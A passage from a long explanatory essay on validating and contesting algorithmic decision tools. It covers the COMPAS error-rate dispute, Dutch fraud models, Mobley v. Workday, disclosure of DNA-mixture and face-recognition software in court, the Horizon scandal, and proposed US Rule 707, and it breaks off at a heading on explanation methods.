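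Mixing up formulas is a failure of verification, because the software did not do what its designers specified. No published study of OxRec's accuracy could have revealed the mistake. Someone could probably have found it in an afternoon by working through a few cases by hand, but the inspectorate says poor monitoring let the faults go unnoticed for years. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (2026) that the errors arose when others implemented the software locally, without the developers' involvement. His explanation defends the original model, but Dutch suspects were scored with the faulty local version.

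Fazel also rejected the inspectorate's criticism that OxRec relies on 16-to-24-year-old data about Swedish prisoners. According to the Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026), part of the Dutch justice ministry, the probation service maintained that the scores were not decisive and served as a "mirror" for professional judgment. But probation staff had heard that their own judgment was as reliable as flipping a coin. The inspectorate did not examine how often officers and judges followed the wrong scores, so the harm is unknown. The probation service said it would suspend the tool.

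### Decisions that change the outcome

A weather forecast is easy to validate because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others have argued that many policy problems are similar because a good prediction is all the decision-maker needs. Wang and colleagues disagree and report finding no real example of such a problem in their review.

A decision based on a model's score can change the outcome the model was predicting. For example, higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and a more expensive loan is harder to repay. A high-risk score can then help cause the outcome that seems to confirm it.

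Feedback can also hide a risk. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital readmission model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This was true in the hospital's records because doctors often sent these patients to intensive care, where they did better. The model could have been accurate on unseen records from the same hospital. But if the hospital had then used its scores to decide who needed intensive care, it would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that kept their risk low.

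Even a correct prediction may not show what to do. A college can correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving to another city. Extra tutoring might keep the first but not the second. To learn whether a decision helps, someone has to compare people who received it with similar people who did not, which can take years for a loan.

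### Relying on a record without understanding

Several philosophers hold that if a system passes all these tests in the place of use, year after year, people may believe its outputs without understanding how it works. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a result deserves trust when a reliable process produced it, and that people can establish this reliability without being able to follow the process. Alex John London compares opaque medical systems with drugs such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed long before anyone knew how it worked. Huang and Grote cite Eamon Duede for the view that opacity has no bearing here on whether the evidence supports the model.

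This is a good reason to separate validation from understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding adds nothing. In the asthma case, the error count could look fine, and the fault was visible only to someone who saw what the model had learned and knew how the hospital treated asthma patients. Huang and Grote report the reply that explanations are at best a sanity check, and that cleaner data or software for detecting unfamiliar cases would help more. Neither would obviously have helped in the asthma case, since the records were correct and the patients were of a familiar kind.

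The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than most scoring systems meet. A drug trial compares what happens to people who take the drug with what happens to people who don't. The accuracy figures for COMPAS measure only whether its predictions come true. An equivalent trial of COMPAS would compare the arrests, missed court dates and days in jail of defendants whose judges saw the score with those of similar defendants whose judges did not.

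Huang and Grote accept that ordinary people can't evaluate a model themselves and must rely on experts to test and monitor it, as they rely on scientists. But Houston's school district never audited its teacher scores, Canada's prison service did no research on its five tools, and the Dutch probation service missed its swapped formulas for years. The track-record argument doesn't support a system without a track record, so it fits well with Wang and colleagues' demand that developers and agencies justify a tool before using it, instead of leaving others to prove that it does harm.

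In a 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues went further and called this whole way of making decisions presumptively illegitimate. In the published version of 2024, they argue that it fails "on its own terms". They examined eight tools and found at least partial evidence of seven flaws in each. However, they chose the tools for their importance and available documentation, and some of the evidence is circumstantial. The study is therefore a better reason to demand proof from each developer than to assume that every tool would fail.

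The track-record argument matters most when an opaque model is much more accurate than one people can follow, but the difference is often small. Wang and colleagues cite research in which well-designed formulas that a person can work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. The credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models performed only slightly better than simpler ones, and chose the simpler ones because people could interpret them.

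## Proving discrimination by a system that cannot be inspected

A tool can have a good overall error rate and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. Whether an outsider can prove discrimination without inspecting the model depends on the kind alleged.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. *Disparate impact* means that a rule that doesn't mention the characteristic still disadvantages one group more than others, and whoever uses the rule cannot justify it, for example by showing that the job requires it. Disparate impact does not require intent. *Proxy discrimination* happens when a seemingly neutral feature stands in for a protected characteristic. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a postal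 code, which may correlate with nationality or ethnicity. An employer who uses postal codes to keep a group out is engaging in disparate treatment. If a model learns the same pattern from old hiring records without anyone intending it, disparate impact fits better.

Suppose a screening program rejects 60% of applicants over 40 and 30% of younger ones. Anyone who has the applicants' ages and results can calculate these rates without seeing the code. The gap is enough to start a disparate impact case but may not be enough to win it. The employer can reply that the program screens for a recent certificate that the job requires, and both sides then need evidence about whether people with the certificate do the job better.

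Rejection rates can't show whether a hiring program uses age. To find out, an investigator has to see the inputs or rerun the program on the same application with only the age changed. A proxy for age is harder to find because the program may have no age field to change. The investigator then needs the list of inputs and enough data to check whether one of them, such as year of graduation, predicts age better than it predicts job performance. The training data can show where the pattern came from, such as managers who used to reject older applicants. This evidence concerns groups and rarely shows what went wrong for one person, such as someone wrongfully arrested after a mistaken face match.

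### COMPAS error rates by race

In 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica ran the best-known outcome test, on COMPAS, the risk tool in Eric Loomis's case. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters never saw the formula. They used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, kept only those scored before trial, and looked up who was arrested again within two years. They counted scores of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk".

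| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rearrested, but rated low risk (miss rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk and in fact rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The company called the difference in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Flores and co-authors on the US federal courts'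 website, also concluded that ProPublica had not shown racial bias. The difference in errors persists when the cutoff for a higher-risk rating is raised above 5, which some critics thought was too low.

ProPublica also compared defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later conduct, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because the comparison left out many of the tool's questions, and the answers to some of them may differ by race. The reporters would have needed the formula to find out which questions affect the score.

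ProPublica's data also mistakenly included some people who were rearrested but whom it could not have followed for two full years, while dropping similar people who were not rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) corrected this, and the overall rearrest rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and miss rates barely changed, so the disparity remains. Northpointe's preferred measure, the share of people rated higher-risk who were rearrested, is more sensitive to the mistake.

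### Why both sides' figures can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were measuring quantities that constrain each other. Within one group, her result links the base rate (p), the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate or miss rate (FNR), and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

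Take a group of N people. It contains pN reoffenders, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong flags. The group has (1 − p)N non-reoffenders. Dividing the wrong flags by this number cancels N and gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

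If two groups have the same PPV and miss rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of reoffenders) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged (30% of all flags) | 150 | 90 |
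| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A developer could force the false positive rates to match, but bringing the first group down to 13% while keeping its PPV at 0.7 would mean missing 70% of its reoffenders instead of 30%. In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable for any tool whose flags were equally reliable in both groups. This applies to a judge's guesses, a formula on a card and a secret model alike, because the derivation uses only counts.

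So a gap in false positive rates does not by itself prove that the developer used race or built the tool badly. But the identity doesn't prove that COMPAS is free of discrimination either. The identity doesn't fix the size of the gap, which would be smaller with a more accurate tool. With a PPV of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example fall to 10% and about 4%. The base rates it uses are also rates of arrest, not of crime, so part of the gap that looks unavoidable may come from uneven policing.

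Algebra also cannot determine which quantity ought to be equal, because that depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova worked out the case in which a high score brings a heavier penalty. Suppose, as an invented example, that a higher-risk rating meant an extra year in custody. Among Broward defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants would then serve on average about 2.6 months more than white defendants, which is 12 months times the difference in false positive rates. If the score led to a place in a treatment programme instead, the same gap would give Black defendants more help. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. That seems right, and it's why more data on COMPAS would not have ended the argument.

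### Dutch fraud models

Investigators of the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal had both evidence of outcomes and access to the model. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay large sums, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. According to the government's answers to the lower house of parliament, the authority ran a risk model every month from April 2013 to November 2019 to select benefit applications for checking. The civil servants who checked the applications were not told why the model had selected them.

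The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model's inputs and found that the applicant's nationality had fed one of its indicators from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Someone without access to the model could have suspected this but could not have proved it. The authority judged this use of nationality discriminatory and fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

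The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights wanted to know whether the known cases were isolated or structural, according to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the institute analysed every application from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face checks or enforcement.

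Knowing that the model used nationality makes it hard to attribute the doubled selection rate entirely to more mistakes on the forms. The selection rate, in turn, gives some indication of how many parents were affected, which the presence of nationality in the model doesn't show. The model doesn't account for the whole scandal, because officials and a harsh repayment policy determined what happened after a check. It took years for any of this to come out. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the authority first stopped using the model because it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints, and ended it for good in July 2020 because the model did not meet data protection rules.

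People other than regulators rarely get this kind of access. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities for their welfare-fraud detection systems, and only Rotterdam handed over the model, the source code and the training data. With all three, the reporters could trace which personal details the city had fed into the model and how the model turned them into a suspicion score.

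*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes how the city tried to avoid such problems in advance. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose a type of model that people can read, left out nationality and gender, and tried to leave out obvious proxies. Its developers compared error rates by group and found that the model still wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, so they reweighted the training data until the gap nearly closed. When the city tried it on real applications in 2023, the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it.

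Amsterdam had everything that critics of opaque systems ask for, including a readable model and full access. The model was still biased, and counting errors by group revealed the bias, first in the lab and then in a pilot with new applicants. Most agencies do not run such a pilot. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

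### Mobley v. Workday

In the main American case about hiring software, nobody outside Workday, the company that makes it, has yet tested the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants through Workday, and all of them rejected him (Montgomery 2026, *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*). He told the Wall Street Journal that one rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him think no human had read his application (Financial Express, *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*). His inference is reasonable, but an automatic rejection may still have a lawful reason.

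Mobley sued Workday in 2023. Its main defence is that employers, not its software, make the decisions. A spokesperson told ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that the tools look only at job qualifications, not at race, age or disability. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the case based on the argument about employer control. She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday is an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", because it was plausible that they had given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, leaving his claim of disparate impact. In 2025 she allowed the age claims to go forward collectively, so that Mobley could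 notify other applicants and invite them to join.

Lin's latest ruling, of 22 June 2026, again let most of the case continue, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Claims under California's employment law survive because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Lin held that Workday can be held liable under that law for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, whom HR Dive describes as a cancer survivor with asthma. Hughes alleges that the tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern that fits treatment and recovery, and screen people out on that basis. Lin threw out a new claim about discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about Workday's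 screening of its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them.

None of these rulings found that the software discriminates. At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. Workday says its tools ignore protected traits. If true, that would answer a charge of disparate treatment, but not the charge that the tools use proxies for those traits. An employment gap, for example, can bear on an applicant's qualifications but can also result from cancer treatment. The plaintiffs still have to show from actual outcomes that older, Black or disabled applicants fared worse. That may be difficult, because many employers use the software and they may not know who has a disability.

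Montgomery criticises the defence that "the employer decides", arguing that the employer's reviewer sees a recommendation but not the reasoning behind it, and tends to defer to it. If so, the employer decides only formally. But whether reviewers defer is also a question of fact, and the answer may differ among Workday's customers. An employer who advances many low-ranked applicants, for example, is making its own decisions.

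Applicants in Mobley's position can no longer count on federal agencies for help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment discrimination laws, supported him earlier in the case and cited its own guidance on AI hiring tools, which it later deleted. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private plaintiffs can still rely on disparate impact, as Lin's rulings in 2026 confirm, because Congress wrote it into the main employment discrimination law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. A few states and cities also require bias audits of hiring tools. But for disparate impact claims, which outsiders can prove from outcomes, applicants have lost the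 help of an agency that could demand employers' records without first filing a lawsuit.

### Testing a tool with invented applicants

People who cannot get data on a system's real decisions can sometimes test it by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for one detail and counting how often the results differ. They don't need the system's code or the vendor's cooperation. For example, one version of a CV might mention a year of "medical leave" and the other a year of "personal leave". If only the medical-leave version advances in 140 of 1,000 pairs, and only the personal-leave version in 20, the wording almost certainly matters, because the two numbers would be about equal if it had no effect.

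Chad Markey, a medical student, tried something similar after a run of rejections from the 82 residency programmes (hospital training posts for new doctors) he had applied to. He had good grades and at least ten published papers, but he had taken three leaves of absence because of an autoimmune disease, and his record classed them as voluntary. He suspected that Cortex, a screening tool from the company Thalamus that about 1,500 programmes use, was responsible. He had no access to the live tool, so he used AI coding assistants to reconstruct it from the company's patents and tested the reconstruction on 6,000 synthetic applicants. It scored applications that gave an accurate medical description of a leave far higher than those that said "personal reasons". Wired investigated his story, and Futurism and the employment-law column Labor Days retell it.

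This is evidence about Markey's reconstruction, which may differ from the software Thalamus used. Companies patent things they never build, and a patent leaves out many details that he or the coding assistants had to fill in. Thalamus denied that it had scored or ranked any applicant in that cycle, and it promises "no automatic filtering, selection or rejection" on its website. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) says that Cortex extracts grades from transcripts and converts them to a common scale. Markey received ten offers after emailing programmes directly, but a personal email draws attention to an application in any case, so the offers don't show what the software had done with the original one. Futurism nonetheless treats them as conclusive evidence.

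There is stronger evidence for a separate complaint about Cortex, that it showed wrong grades. Physicians reported seeing them in the live system, and an editorial in the medical journal Laryngoscope described persistent errors. The company's chief executive attributed the shifting grades to a display fault that appeared when users clicked too fast. Anyone with a transcript can check a grade, but checking for a penalty on sick leave would require running paired applications through the live tool, which Thalamus could do itself or let an outsider do.

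Even a test on the live system covers only the details that the tester thinks to vary. Changing the name on a CV may show that the system reacts to names but miss that it penalises a combination of school, district and employment gaps. Such a test also can't measure disparate impact, which depends on who actually applies.

### Are algorithms easier to convict than people?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that, under the right rules, algorithms make discrimination easier to prove. Discrimination by a person is hard to prove, they argued, because a manager who turned down a woman can give many plausible reasons, may believe them, and cannot replay the decision with a male applicant. The makers of a model, by contrast, must choose an outcome to predict, a set of inputs and a set of training cases. Each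 choice can leave a record that a court can examine, and the finished model can be run again with one fact changed.

The Dutch childcare benefits case supports the view that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person's decisions. The regulator could find nationality in the model, whereas a caseworker with the same prejudice would probably have left no trace of it. COMPAS gives partial support. ProPublica could count its errors because each defendant had a recorded score, which a judge relying on instinct would not have produced.

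The weakness of this argument is that it assumes the right rules are in place. Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge that the benefit depends on keeping the data and models and opening them to scrutiny. When reporters asked dozens of Dutch cities for this access, only one provided it, and Loomis never saw the weights behind his scores. Without access, a vendor's software can be harder to question than a manager, who at least has to answer under oath.

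Replaying a decision also works less well when a model relies on proxies. If the model has no field for race, a tester cannot change the race and rerun it. The tester could change the name, school and address together, but it would be unclear whether a different result came from race or from a difference that an employer may lawfully consider. A replay is therefore not complete proof in such cases. Courts would have to settle the same question about a human decision, though, so the problem is not a reason to forgo testing the model.

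A further objection is that a flawed model used by hundreds of firms may reject the same person everywhere, as Mobley alleges, while one prejudiced manager affects only the applicants at one firm. But the model's wide use also produces thousands of comparable decisions, which a statistical case needs. Whether applicants gain on balance therefore depends mostly on whether the firms keep the results and whether a court, a regulator or a public records law can make the firms disclose them.

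## Machine output as evidence in court

Prosecutors in a criminal trial can use a machine's output as evidence, such as a software analysis linking a defendant to DNA on a gun. Courts test most evidence by cross-examination. A lawyer can ask an eyewitness how far away she stood and whether she was wearing her glasses, but nobody can question a program, and the technician who ran it may know only how to operate it. The company that wrote the program knows more but may treat the code as a trade secret. A defendant who gets the code still needs an expert to read it, and many can't afford one.

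### The American test for expert evidence

US federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told them to assess whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and whether it fits the facts of the case. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method or measured its error rate, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party offering the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury or judge, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Some state courts have kept the older *Frye* test, which depends on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method.

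Machine output can meet one of the last two requirements of Rule 702, that the method be reliable, without meeting the other, that the method be reliably applied to the facts of the case. A study using sharp passport photographs may show that a face-matching program is reliable in general, but it provides little evidence that the program works on the image the police had in the case before the court, a blurred still from a shop's ceiling camera.

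### DNA mixtures and the source code

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found two guns and a ski mask along the men's escape routes. Traditional DNA analysis pointed to Pickett as the main source of two samples from the mask. The samples from the guns did not meet the criteria for that analysis, so the State sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to one of the guns.

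Traditional analysis measures the lengths of DNA fragments at set locations. One person has at most two lengths at each location, so an analyst can compare them directly with a suspect's. In a mixture from several people, the lengths overlap. If the sample is also very small, some fragments may go undetected and stray ones from contamination may appear. TrueAllele models these effects and calculates a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed data if the suspect contributed to the sample divided by the probability if an unrelated person did instead.

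A ratio of 1,000 multiplies the odds that the suspect is the source by 1,000, which is different from making those odds 1,000 to 1. If any one of 100,000 people could have left the DNA and there is no other evidence, the ratio raises the odds that it was the suspect from about 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 100. Small faults in the software can have large effects, because in the simplest case the ratios from separate DNA locations are multiplied together. A fault that doubled the ratio at each of 20 locations would make the combined ratio about a million times too high.

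Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining Mark Perlin, the State's expert and a co-founder of Cybergenetics. Perlin replied that they didn't need it. He cited more than thirty validation studies and publications, and said outsiders could test the program online. The code had about 170,000 lines, which he estimated would take one person eight and a half years to read. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert look at it under video surveillance, taking notes by hand, with an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach of the agreement.

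In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division instead held that the defence was entitled to the code and related records, such as bug reports, under a protective order. To get this access, a defendant must show a "particularized need" by making a specific request and giving a rational basis for it, usually with an expert's support, and Pickett had done so. The judges noted that Perlin had not mentioned that he and his employees took part in the validation studies, and that no independent party had ever checked whether the code correctly carried out the method. Upturn, an advocacy group that filed a brief, added that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study the State had cited.

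New York City's DNA program shows why it matters which version of a program was validated. According to Upturn's brief, Pickett's expert Nathaniel Adams had examined the program's code and found that it did not implement the method used in its validation studies, so those studies had tested a different program.

The judges also relied on reports of coding errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. STRmix (2021) objected that several briefs in the case contained false statements about its software. In a later New Jersey case against a defendant named Caneiro, prosecutors argued that extensive testing on samples with known contributors was better evidence than a code review. They complained that most of the defence experts had never tried STRmix.

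The prosecutors have a point, because testing a program on known samples shows how often it is wrong, which reading its code does not. But the tests cover only the kinds of mixture that the testers include, and a program that does well on mixtures from two people may fail on mixtures from four. In a draft review published in June 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded that too little data was public for outsiders to assess how reliable DNA-mixture interpretation is, including the software. Independent tests with published results would therefore probably do more to establish how reliable the software is than Pickett's access to the code. The code is still needed to check that the program used on a defendant's sample is the one that passed the tests, and to look for faults that appear only with unusual samples.

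### Face matches that never reach the jury

A face-recognition program compares a face in an image with a database of photographs and lists the closest matches. It can return a list even if the culprit isn't in the database. The police usually treat a match as a lead and then show the person's photograph to a witness. This is a weak check because the program has selected someone who looks like the culprit, so an honest witness may easily pick the wrong person.

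After a robbery at a shop in West New York, New Jersey, a state police investigator searched for a match to the robber's face and found none, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024). He offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where someone took several stills from it and identified Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked Arteaga from a set of photographs, though one of them had not been in the shop during the robbery.

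The defence requested thirteen items of information about the search, including the source code, and the trial judge refused. Mawla (2023), writing for a panel of three appeal judges in *State v. Arteaga*, reversed that order. The New Jersey State Bar Foundation quotes his reasoning that the items had "a direct link to testing FRT's reliability" (FRT is face-recognition technology).

In a case like Arteaga's, the source code is probably among the least useful things to disclose. His lawyers would learn more from the stills used in New York, any edits to them, the other faces on the list, and the program's error rate on images of that quality. The failed first search is also worth knowing about, but it doesn't clear him, because New York had his photograph from old convictions and the database searched first may not have.

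New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed the ruling in June 2026. Police had used face recognition to identify Tybear Miles as a suspect in a 2021 killing. His sister, his former girlfriend and two other people then recognised him in footage from nearby cameras, but no footage showed the shooting and no witness named him as the gunman (Law.co, *State v. Tybear Miles*). The trial judge had ordered prosecutors to hand over the same thirteen items. NJSACOP (2025), an association of police chiefs, objected that the search had played a minimal role and that the State did not plan to mention it at trial.

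The justices unanimously held that what a defendant gets "remains a case-specific inquiry", according to Appellate Law NJ (2026). *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use* (Knapp, 2026) reported that prosecutors must at least identify the technology they used. The court did not decide whether a defendant might need the source code in another case. Putting identification first seems sensible, since a defendant who doesn't know which program the police used can't look up tests of it. The chiefs' argument also shows the limits of *Daubert*. If prosecutors present only the witnesses, they never have to prove that the program is reliable, even though it led the police to the defendant.

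Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, after a state police search matched a still from the shop's video to his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him from a photo line-up. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he had not committed, and his case never went to trial. In a settlement in June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, audit its earlier cases, and stop making arrests based solely on a face match or on a line-up that directly follows one. The new rule might have helped Williams by making the police look for independent evidence first, whereas better access to code would not have helped him.

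By January 2025, the Washington Post had documented at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a facial recognition match. The true number is probably higher, since police often don't tell defendants that they used facial recognition. The count can't show how often matches are wrong, because nobody publishes the total number of arrests that follow a match.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

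Ordinary accounting software produced the most damaging evidence of this kind. From 1999 the British Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, leaving courts to presume that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This made the Horizon cases harder to defend, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

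Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her expert asked for more of Horizon's records, and a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's faults properly or disclose them.

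By then, a civil case brought by 555 subpostmasters had exposed many of the faults. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing, was important evidence. The subpostmasters needed that log to challenge the program, but they didn't need to read all of its code.

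Horizon processed most transactions correctly, but that record could easily mislead a jury. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts twelve times a year, and a bug creates a large false shortfall in one of every 10,000 balances. The software is right 99.99% of the time but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 12, half of the subpostmasters with a large shortfall are innocent. To judge one of them, a court needs to know how often the software produces false shortfalls compared with how often people steal.

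Parliament quashed many of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024 but did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change it. One difficulty is deciding which computer evidence a new rule should cover, since few people want a hearing every time a text message is used as evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, an expert who relies on a program must satisfy Rule 702, but it is unclear whether the rule applies when a party offers the program's output directly, or through someone who merely "pressed the button". *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes how a committee of judges and lawyers proposed to close this gap with a new Rule 707. A party offering "machine-generated evidence" without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the output would count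 as expert testimony had it come from a human.

The committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and most commenters thought the wording was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the literal wording covers any computer printout. The American Association for Justice feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit.

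Commenters also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. One witness, in testimony included in a U.S. Courts hearing packet (2026), had found no case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both claims can be true, because face matching and many other forensic tools are not generative. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

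Others worried about the cost of experts for poorer litigants. Some wanted to require an expert every time, while their opponents thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. In May 2026 the committee drafted a compromise that covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

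The draft's explanatory note says judges should usually find that a system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the output can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Evidence of accuracy can thus make up for the lack of an explanation, provided the tests resemble the case at hand. The note also tells judges to consider whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. Because lawyers can't cross-examine a machine in front of the jury, the note suggests warning jurors that the output may be wrong.

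Even so, the revised rule would probably not have applied to any of the disputes above if they had arisen in US federal court. An expert testified about TrueAllele's results, the police used face matches mainly to find suspects, and an accounting system like Horizon may not count as artificial intelligence.

The committee did not put the new version out for comment. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At expert panels in Boston on 15 October, speakers struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were moving towards shelving the project.

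## What explanation methods reveal about a decision

The draft note on Rule 707 would make judges wary of any system that nobody can explain. An expert who has to explain a trained model usually uses one of a few standard methods, which address narrower questions than the affected person is likely to ask.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output, rather than a plausible story. Even a faithful explanation can leave out what matters most to the person affected by the decision. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have both an income under $30,000 a year and debts over $10,000, and approves everyone else.

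| | Debts of $10,000 or less | Debts over $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $30,000 or more | Approved | Approved |
| Income under $30,000 | Approved | Refused |

One applicant's file shows an income of $27,000 and debts of $12,000, so the lender refuses her a loan. She earns $34,000, but the file still has the salary from her previous job.

### Models that people can read

If the lender publishes its rule, nobody needs a separate method to explain it. The applicant can see why the lender refused her and which changes would have led to approval. She can also see that the rule uses income, so she has reason to ask what income the lender has on file. But the rule alone doesn't show that the figure is out of date.

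Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, count several other kinds of model as readable, including decision trees (branching sequences of simple questions) and generalized additive models (which add up a separate score for each input). Readability also depends on size, since most people can follow one short tree but not the hundreds of trees whose answers a random forest combines.

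Now suppose the lender uses a neural network that makes exactly the same decisions, and nobody has written down the rule. *Post hoc* methods try to explain such a model after training, often by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes.

### Shares of the credit: LIME and SHAP

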